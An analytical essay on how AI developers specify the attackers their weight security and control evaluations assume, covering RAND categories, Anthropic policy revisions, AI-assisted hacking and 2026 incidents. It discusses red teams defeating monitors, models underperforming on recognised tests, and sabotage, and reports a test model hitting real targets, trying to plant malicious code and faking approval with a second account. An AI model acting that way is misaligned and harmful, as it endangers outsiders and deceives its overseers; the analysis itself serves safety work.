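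The answer can also depend on who is paying. If a theft would cost the company $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion, a company that thinks an attempt 10 per cent likely has no financial reason to buy the defence, although society would gain from it. The calculation treats all losses as money, but for a catastrophe that kills many people, most readers would probably want a larger safety margin than one based on average losses.

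### When rivals have similar models

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky imagined ten companies with similarly capable models. He said that protecting one or even three of them extremely well against theft would do little for safety, since a state could steal from the rest.

If a state that failed against one developer had a 90 per cent chance of getting an equivalent model elsewhere, protecting that developer's weights would prevent only a tenth of the $100 billion harm in the calculation above. The chance of an attempt would again have to exceed 33 per cent for the defence to be worth its cost. Ben might then agree with Ana without changing his view of either the attacker or the harm.

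Karnofsky contrasted theft with sabotage, such as a hidden flaw that makes a model serve someone else. If an attacker sabotaged the models at seven of the ten companies, the world would still be much better off with three sound models than with none. Protection against sabotage therefore helps even if only a few companies have it.

The defence in the example shows the difference, if it works equally well against theft and sabotage. A state that wants a copy of any one model and makes a single attempt will choose an unprotected company, so its chance of success stays at 80 per cent until all ten companies have the defence. If the state instead tries to sabotage all ten companies' models, an average of two escape sabotage when no company has the defence. Each company that adds it raises that average by 0.6, so it reaches eight when all ten have it.

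For this reason, Karnofsky has considered shifting the emphasis from extreme protection against theft to extreme protection against sabotage, which could come from people or from AI models. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) describes one such project, a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. A company that prepares only for an extremely capable thief may be making a conservative assumption about the attacker's skill while overlooking attackers who aim at sabotage.

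The argument about theft does not excuse a developer with a clear lead. If all ten companies accepted it, none would protect its weights. Williams and Freund consider this collective action problem real and conclude that Anthropic, by its own logic, should push harder for regulation.

Karnofsky thinks some AI companies do not want to slow down and would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity, so he does not see the AI race as a coordination problem. A company's offer to match its rivals' security would be useful if most developers would accept strict security as long as the others did. If Karnofsky is right, such an offer would achieve little, and strong security across the industry would depend on governments. He told 80,000 Hours that he saw no way to get the risk from AI down to a low level without government policy.

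### The April 2026 access to Claude Mythos Preview

The chat group that got into Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which included a contractor, apparently used no sophisticated methods. According to The Next Web, the group guessed the model's location from how Anthropic had named other models. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that the guess also relied on information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group supported its story with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

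Anthropic later gave a somewhat different account of the route used in what appears to be the same incident. In ai.rud.is's summary, contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key to several models. They could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and found that nobody had accessed any weights. Neither account involves resources close to a state's.

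The contractors' starting access mattered more than their skill. A specification that described outsiders as brilliant hackers with no help from a supplier's staff would have missed this group. Developers can make very conservative assumptions about one attribute of the attacker and careless ones about another.

The incident also supports the concern Karnofsky had published two months earlier about neglecting ordinary security. Better control of suppliers' access would help against contractors, criminals and states, because a state can use any route that a contractor can. Such work is worth doing whichever attacker a company assumes, if the cost is reasonable.

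The group showed journalists that it had access, which a foreign intelligence service would be very unlikely to do. Known incidents will therefore tend to involve careless or boastful attackers, so they don't show that states matter less. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum had got in, China already had too. It is fair to infer that China could have got in, but he offered no evidence that it had.

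Lindner was more persuasive about how many people had access. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but he estimated that thousands of their employees could probably use it, which made a leak nearly inevitable. A company that wants to assume less about its attackers could start by giving fewer people access.

Anthropic could end this access, which it could not do after a theft of the weights. This difference is a reason to put the largest margins where a mistake would be permanent, and to rely more on quick detection elsewhere. However, the use went undetected for two weeks, which shows that detection still needs improvement.

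On 5 May, two weeks after Bloomberg's report, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its research into extreme security from mid-May to the end of September. It moved the resources to a broad programme of small security improvements, which it expected to improve safety more in the near term. Anthropic does not connect the decision with the Mythos incident. The change is consistent with RAND's general advice to put one security level's measures in place before investing heavily in the next, because the cost rises steeply.

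### Conservative red teams in control evaluations

The same choice arises when the assumed attacker is the developer's own model. Safeguards that hold against a worst-case red team support a stronger safety claim, because the claim does not depend on an exact estimate of the model's ability. The reasons for a margin against states also apply here, since a model might have methods its testers have not thought of, and some sabotage, such as tampering with a successor's training, could be very difficult to reverse.

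A worst-case red team, however, may defeat every safeguard the developer could realistically use. In METR's exercise at Anthropic, for example, the best human strategy defeated a monitor that did very well against a model's attacks. Such a failure reveals a weakness but does not help the developer choose between imperfect safeguards.

Suppose that three monitors catch 1, 2 and 2 per cent of a worst-case team's attacks, but 50, 80 and 95 per cent of the attacks that the current model could devise (invented figures again). The last two monitors score equally badly on the worst-case test, although the second misses four times as many realistic attacks as the third. The company could avoid relying on monitors by having people check everything the model does or by denying it access to anything important, but it would then lose much of the benefit of using the model.

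The pressure Karnofsky describes could also affect these tests. If failure meant withdrawing a valuable model, staff would have a reason to choose a weaker red team or to dismiss a strong one as unrealistic. The strong red team might in fact be unrealistic, which makes the bias hard to detect. A developer can reduce the problem by committing to the red team's affordances before anyone sees the results.

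A realistic red team gives more useful results for current decisions, but its strength depends on measurements that the model could distort. When testers measure a model's skill, the model itself produces the data. A state can also hide its abilities from RAND's experts, but most of the data for their estimates comes from other sources. The margin added to the model's measured skill should therefore be larger when nearly all the evidence comes from tests that the model might recognise. It can be smaller when other evidence agrees, such as the model's performance on tasks where it has no apparent reason to underperform.

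Developers who agree about the attacker may still disagree about the harm, and a stronger or weaker red team would not settle that disagreement. Two developers may agree, for example, that there is only a 2 per cent chance that a model will attempt serious sabotage. At that probability, the $2 billion defence in the example pays only if the loss would exceed about $167 billion. A developer thinking of a damaged software project will reject the defence, while one thinking of a corrupted line of future models may accept it.

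Control evaluations have a practical advantage over tests of weight security because a company can test the same safeguards against both a worst-case and a realistic red team. It cannot hire a hostile state to attack its weights. The company can use the realistic result to decide what to improve first and the worst-case result to limit what it claims. If the realistic team starts to succeed with methods that only the worst-case team could use before, that is a warning that the safety margin is shrinking.

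### Between the two positions

A company can also assume a strong attacker when it assesses risk but set more modest targets for its own actions. Karnofsky argues that Anthropic's old policy was meant to do three things at once: describe what would make AI safe worldwide, assess the current risk, and push the company to improve. The new policy separates these into recommendations for the industry, Risk Reports, and a roadmap of achievable goals. This answers much of the objection to conservative assumptions, because a company can report, without triggering a pause, that a state attacker would probably succeed. But it also removes much of the penalty for leaving the problem unsolved.

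Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could restore some of that pressure by committing to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or by requiring its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. A company can keep a promise about effort without knowing whether the effort will stop a state attacker.

Another compromise, which the SL5 Standard proposes, is to prepare security measures now and activate them later. Similarly, although RAND advises companies to take the levels in order, it says a company that needs several levels within a few years should begin the slowest measures early, alongside the basic ones. Preparation can also let a company test how burdensome the measures are instead of guessing. By October 2026, Anthropic had built prototype environments with extreme security and run its own workloads in them to see how much they would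 reduce productivity. It had given less attention to the corresponding physical security. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but in October it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future.

This approach depends on starting early enough and on recognising when to activate the defences. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it aims to finish its broad programme of security improvements by July 2027. If both dates are right, the models most worth stealing could arrive several months before this basic security work is finished.

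Karnofsky also favours arguing each case separately. He thinks detailed lists of safeguards make sense only where developers understand fairly well what works, as he believes they do for ASL-3. For more capable models, he would prefer a process similar to the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Each developer would make its own argument that the risk is low, covering certain required topics. The assumed attacker could then fit the model, its users and its competitors, and a company would not have to spend heavily on a threat that did not apply.

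Unlike a drug company, which has to convince a regulator, an AI developer may mainly have to convince itself that its case is sound. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the model is highly capable and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. In most cases, the company that would pay for a stronger defence also decides whether it has assumed a strong enough attacker.

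## How the assumptions have changed

A developer can change its assumed attacker by rewriting its policy, and anyone can then compare the old text with the new. The assumed attacker can also change while the text stays the same, if the people or models it describes become more capable. For example, since 2024 Anthropic has included hacktivists among the attackers it means to stop, but a hacktivist in 2026 may have AI agents that do the work of a skilled team.

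### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The table lists the versions that changed which attackers the company should stop or when it should start to consider stronger attackers.

| Version | Change to the assumed attacker |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Security for the next class of models should keep out non-state attackers and make theft costly for states |
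| 2.0, October 2024 | Lists of attackers in and out of scope replace the general category of non-state attackers |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold covers models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | All sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders go out of scope |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Roughly SL4 becomes a recommendation to the whole industry, while Anthropic's own plan is to keep at least ASL-3 |
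| 3.3, May 2026 | The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons changes |
| 3.4, July 2026 | "Dramatic acceleration" of AI research counts only if overall progress speeds up |

The 2023 version gave some protection against states by aiming to make theft expensive for them. This aim was modest, because a state may be willing to pay, but it covered the targeted state operations that ASL-3 later excluded.

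The 2024 rewrite included more detail about the attackers and less about the defences. In the comments on the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, one participant complained that Anthropic had replaced various specific measures with security themes. Another replied that the new standard was much clearer about whom the company had to defend against. The critic came to agree that a company should not commit to particular measures before it knows which ones matter most.

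Anthropic also stopped covering two kinds of attack in that rewrite. It had promised to protect even its less capable models against distillation and "scaled attacks", but withdrew this promise because those models had not reached a dangerous level of ability. The second kind was escape by the model itself. According to the forum post, the 2023 policy covered "containment", which includes stopping a model from copying itself out, although it required little of this at ASL-3. The 2024 policy covered only security. A year later, the policy committed Anthropic to address misalignment in future models that passed a certain threshold (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

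Anthropic also made a less visible change to how it specifies the effort testers should expect from an attacker. Its 2023 policy used fixed numbers, such as a sixfold buffer between the tested model and a dangerous one. Since 2024, testers have had to match the effort they expect from potential adversaries, because Anthropic considered the science too immature for a precise buffer. Testers can now assume a stronger adversary without a policy change, but outsiders can no longer tell from the policy how strong an adversary they assume.

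### The May 2025 amendment

Before 14 May 2025, ASL-3 explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect that day, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic gave separate reasons for the two kinds of capability that called for ASL-3 security. For weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards that works for many different requests) than through theft, so the few employees capable of stealing the weights added little risk. For models that could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, it expected the harm to come mainly from a model sabotaging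 the company from inside, which does not require theft.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, published a criticism the day after the activation. He was somewhat sympathetic to the reasoning about weapons, but warned that someone might steal a model for another purpose and it could then spread widely.

Greenblatt disagreed much more strongly about AI research. A model that can replace a junior researcher is faster and cheaper than a person, and better at some narrow tasks. He guessed that such a model would make AI research about 1.5 times as fast, and a less careful developer that stole it could benefit too. ASL-3 also had to be sufficient for every later model below the next threshold, which he thought models might not reach until AI had made research about five times as fast. At that speed, a thief with enough computing power could do a year's research in about ten weeks. He suggested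 that the junior-researcher threshold should trigger the next security standard, ASL-4, even though he did not expect it to stop a determined state.

His argument is stronger than Anthropic's on this point. The same model could both sabotage the company that built it and be dangerous if stolen, so the first danger is no reason to discount the second. Anthropic's later policy is partly consistent with his view. It recommends protection against theft by teams backed by leading states once a model can automate research, but sets that threshold far above the work of one junior employee.

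Greenblatt also saw a practical drawback in excluding employees from the assumed attackers. Staff who understand security can judge their company's defences by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves. If the company does not aim to stop theft by employees, they may find it harder to say when its security falls short.

The timing raised the question of whether Anthropic had complied with the old standard until the amendment. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could not rule out that a model needed it. If the defences it had ready met only the new standard, it might have been in breach before the amendment. Greenblatt acknowledged that Anthropic might instead have relied on temporary measures that were too costly to keep, or reached its decision about Opus 4 after changing the policy. The dates are compatible with all of these explanations, so they do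 not establish a breach. Greenblatt did not consider a temporary shortfall for Opus 4 serious, and he thought other companies' security commitments were worse.

### Stronger attackers and weaker promises

The February 2026 rewrite turned SL4 into a recommendation. The policy now looks more demanding in the attackers it assumes but less demanding in its commitments, so the rewrite is hard to call stricter or looser overall.

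Anthropic has since adjusted the thresholds that determine when the stronger attackers matter. Mowshowitz observes that the threshold for novel biological weapons now depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. He finds this reasonable as the main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to the same harm.

The July change to the research threshold makes it a poor guide to the value of a stolen model. Suppose that AI tools double the rate of AI progress while a shortage of chips halves it. Overall progress stays the same, so under version 3.4 it would not count as dramatic acceleration. Anthropic excludes this case because the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI. That makes sense for predicting the pace of AI, but a thief with plenty of chips would still have a tool that doubled the speed of research. Some of these models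 would still meet the threshold's alternative test, which is whether the models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost.

Mowshowitz no longer reads such thresholds literally. If a model technically crossed one but seemed harmless, he would expect a leading developer to change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He would also expect the developer to take precautions over an obviously risky model that had not technically crossed a threshold. He accepts that companies sometimes need to relax their rules, but thinks they should need much better reasons when a particular model is about to cross a threshold.

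### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's clearest recent change made the attacker modestly stronger, when version 3.1 of its framework introduced SL2+ in April 2026.

OpenAI's framework does not allow the same comparison because version 2 does not describe a weight thief. Comparing it with another version can show whether OpenAI added or removed measures, but not whether it expects a more capable thief. OpenAI could specify one in the rewrite it began after the Hugging Face breach.

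### Why headcount and budget go out of date

The headcounts and budgets in RAND's categories used to be reasonable signs of what an operation could do, but they are less reliable if one person can pay for an AI model that does the work of several professionals.

Suppose that a day of skilled security work costs $1,000 from a professional and $50 from a model (invented figures). RAND's OC2 attacker, one person with up to $10,000, could once buy ten days of work. Now the attacker can buy 200 days for the same amount, as much as ten professionals could do in four working weeks. The attacker is still in OC2 by headcount and budget, but the amount of skilled work is closer to what RAND expects from an OC3 syndicate.

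The best recent measurement of this effect comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

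| OpenAI model | Runs in which it compromised the network | Median time | Median cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models worked without human help. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the range to hold for much longer.

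RAND's lowest attacker category, OC1, is an amateur working alone with several days and up to $1,000. That budget would pay for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra, which would take a little over three days if run one after another. Measured by people, time and money, an operation that breaks into a hardened company network can therefore now fall into OC1.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have the same tool. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74 per cent. All twelve runs were on the same network, so they are weak evidence of how the model would do on others.

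The lack of defenders may be the most important of these conditions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol at simulated network attacks (100 per cent average success against 94) and at finding and exploiting software flaws (100 against 85). Its score for evasion hardly changed, at 52 per cent against 51. Irregular also found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The newer model therefore improved at what Zero Energy tests, but much less at avoiding detection, which matters far more when defenders are present. For a company with good monitoring, the risk may have grown less than the range results suggest.

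For attackers with little money, access to an unrestricted model may now matter more than the number of people they can hire. A useful specification would therefore include which AI models the attacker can use and whether their safeguards are on. The models available to an attacker can change quickly. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 only by invitation, but in the opinion of ai.rud.is, GLM 5.3 is already equally capable and available without such restrictions.

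### Evidence from real attacks

Attackers outside the laboratory already use AI this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers malicious activity that the company disrupted on its own services between December 2025 and August 2026. Its threat intelligence team concluded that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. A hacktivist, several people after money and a state espionage operator each kept up campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic judged that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators and specialist knowledge a year earlier.

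In most of the operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack directly, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. A suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate later obtained login credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another intruder went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. RAND's definitions give a lone professional several weeks and a syndicate several months, so a defender who plans around those periods may react too slowly.

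No attacker in these cyber cases used Claude Fable or a Mythos-class model, Anthropic's most capable models, so the cases probably understate what an attacker could do with the best models. But Anthropic selected the most notable cases and says they are not typical. It also had no comparable group of attackers without AI, so its comparison with the previous year is an expert judgement rather than a measurement. The main victims it describes are governments, companies and individuals in other fields, and attacking them is a different task from stealing a large file of weights from a well-guarded AI company.

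"Collapsed" also overstates the change if it applies to everything a state can do. AI can replace much of the skilled computer work in an attack, but it cannot give criminals legal immunity, interception systems or the access an intelligence service has built over decades. Most of the attack routes RAND considered feasible only for its two strongest attacker categories depend on physical access, people, suppliers or privileged access to networks. States can use AI too. The amateur, professional and syndicate categories may therefore merge while a considerable gap remains between them and the most capable states.

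However, states may become less restrained. RAND expects restraint partly because using a secret tool risks exposing it. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that used AI agents to replace tools automatically when security products detected them. This means attackers lose less when the more ordinary parts of an attack are detected, though it doesn't make newly discovered software flaws cheap.

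### How ASL-3 changed without a new version

Anthropic's ASL-3 lists identify most attackers by type instead of by budget. This avoids the problem with RAND's numbers, but protecting against the same types of attacker takes better security each year. The company promises strong protection against hacktivists and organised cybercrime groups, and its own threat report shows both doing things that once required many more skilled people.

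Anthropic's ASL-3 commitment could also come to cover fewer attackers. ASL-3 excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can devise new attacks using zero-days. OpenAI defines its Critical cyber threshold partly by a model's ability to find and exploit zero-days in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A criminal group with such a model would have the attack capability described in Anthropic's exclusion, but it would meet the resource condition only if access to a powerful model counts as a state-level resource. If it does count, many more than ten groups could eventually fall outside the standard. If it doesn't, Anthropic has to be highly protected against criminals with some of the abilities of a state. The policy does not settle this, because Anthropic wrote the exclusion when groups with that attack capability usually had state-level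 resources or backing too.

According to ai.rud.is's summary, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gave three reasons to expect weight security to become harder. First, new computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies. Second, attackers' AI improves faster than defences do. Third, as developers check customers more carefully and make distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. RAND's scores include an attacker's willingness to act, so closing off easier ways to copy a model could increase a company's risk of weight theft.

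### What defenders take for granted

Specifications also make assumptions about the defender's tools, probably most often about encryption. Companies rely on encryption when they store weights or move them between data centres, but they usually don't list this as an assumption.

On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography rely on different mathematics and are not affected. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, but both now plan to move to the newer standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and to move critical systems sooner.

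The companies did not identify the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them protects model weights. American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, as the statement notes, so others could find the same flaws. An attacker who has already recorded an encrypted transfer could read it later if the encryption fails. Stolen weights should lose value as better models replace them, but research secrets or customers' data may stay valuable for longer. A specification should therefore state which kinds of encryption the attacker is assumed unable to break, and until when.

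### When the model attacks someone else

Assumptions about models as attackers changed in the summer of 2026 because Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions during a UK test. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* explains that the evaluation was routine and its permissive conditions were deliberate, but that AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations.

The institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models between 25 and 28 July, according to ai.rud.is. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet. The institute counted 19 separate actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, the model picked the wrong target, tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, and used a second account to make it look like someone else had approved the change. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real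 developers in UK cyber test* reports that the developer refused the code and that the institute found no real-world harm.

Control evaluations often assume that a misaligned model aims to harm its developer. In this incident, the testers had asked for an attack, and the model went beyond the permitted targets, putting at risk people with no connection to the developer or the testers. A specification for such a test should therefore include the model as a possible attacker of outsiders, even if nothing suggests that it has a hidden goal.

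In response, the institute is adding real-time monitoring and finer controls on network access to future evaluations. By the time of the iTnews report, it had also searched around 40,000 records of earlier evaluations, containing almost four million messages, for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. The test conditions do not match commercial use, so the share of runs with unauthorised actions is a poor estimate of how often customers would see them. The results are better evidence of what can happen when a developer or tester removes several safeguards at once.

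In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In the pilot assessment of October 2025, Bowman and colleagues had called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Neither term has a number attached, so it is impossible to tell how much higher Anthropic now considers the risk.

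Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as concluding that its claims supported a rating of "very low" but that it chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. Anthropic had become less confident in the assessment that its models couldn't act covertly, but had not decided that they could. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with the more cautious rating.

The lack of earlier warnings was weak evidence that nothing was wrong. In an assessment of other cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had not warned it of "misalignment of this severity". According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitor examined only 0.2 per cent of the category of traffic in which the cyber incidents behind the changed rating occurred. If ten messages in a run revealed an attack and the monitor sampled each one independently at that rate, it would have only about a 2 per cent chance of seeing any of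 them.

### How policies provide for review

A version log is the simplest way to find out that a developer has changed its assumptions. Anthropic publishes each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, records the differences, and provides marked-up comparisons for several versions, including the one from May 2025. The log worked well in that case, since Greenblatt identified and criticised a change to one footnote within nine days. But a log also contains the company's own description of each change. Anthropic called this one "a minor revision", which Greenblatt doubted, and readers could not settle the matter without knowing how many employees the change affected.

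Change logs don't show when an attacker has become stronger if the text has stayed the same. Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports can help, because each must explain notable changes since the previous one. If the company determines that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed, it must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days.

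The August report shows how periodic review can correct an earlier assumption. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's admission that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". According to ai.rud.is, over nearly a year, about 50,000 people working for outside vendors had used models without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. The same fault had stopped the company from recording what the filters would have flagged. A later search of the surviving records found no evidence of worrying misuse, but Anthropic still raised its February rating for biological risk from "very low" to "low". The February report had been public for months before periodic review revealed that it had omitted this large group of people with unusual access.

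Outside reviewers may catch such problems sooner, or at least challenge the conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR had access to additional non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. A log of wording changes could not have produced that criticism, which concerned the quality of the argument.

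Under the policy, reviewers conducting a full external review must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their own commentary, including on whether the company's redactions were reasonable. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request such a review even when the policy does not otherwise require one. Mowshowitz says the Trust did not use this power for the August report and thinks it should next time. About once a year, a different outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether those procedures led to good decisions.

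OpenAI's independent audits and the EU code's reports to a regulator also bring in outsiders, but neither produces a regular public reassessment of the attacker. Even Anthropic's arrangements leave out offensive hacking, the AI ability that most strengthens thieves. Hacking is not one of the main threats in Anthropic's policy, so it has no threshold there and no chapter or formal rating in the Risk Reports. ai.rud.is found that it was nonetheless the largest cause of change throughout the August report, including in the appendix on weight security. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to include, but thinks a developer has to deal with them in practice. For example, a hacking model could help someone steal the weights of a model that is dangerous in other ways.
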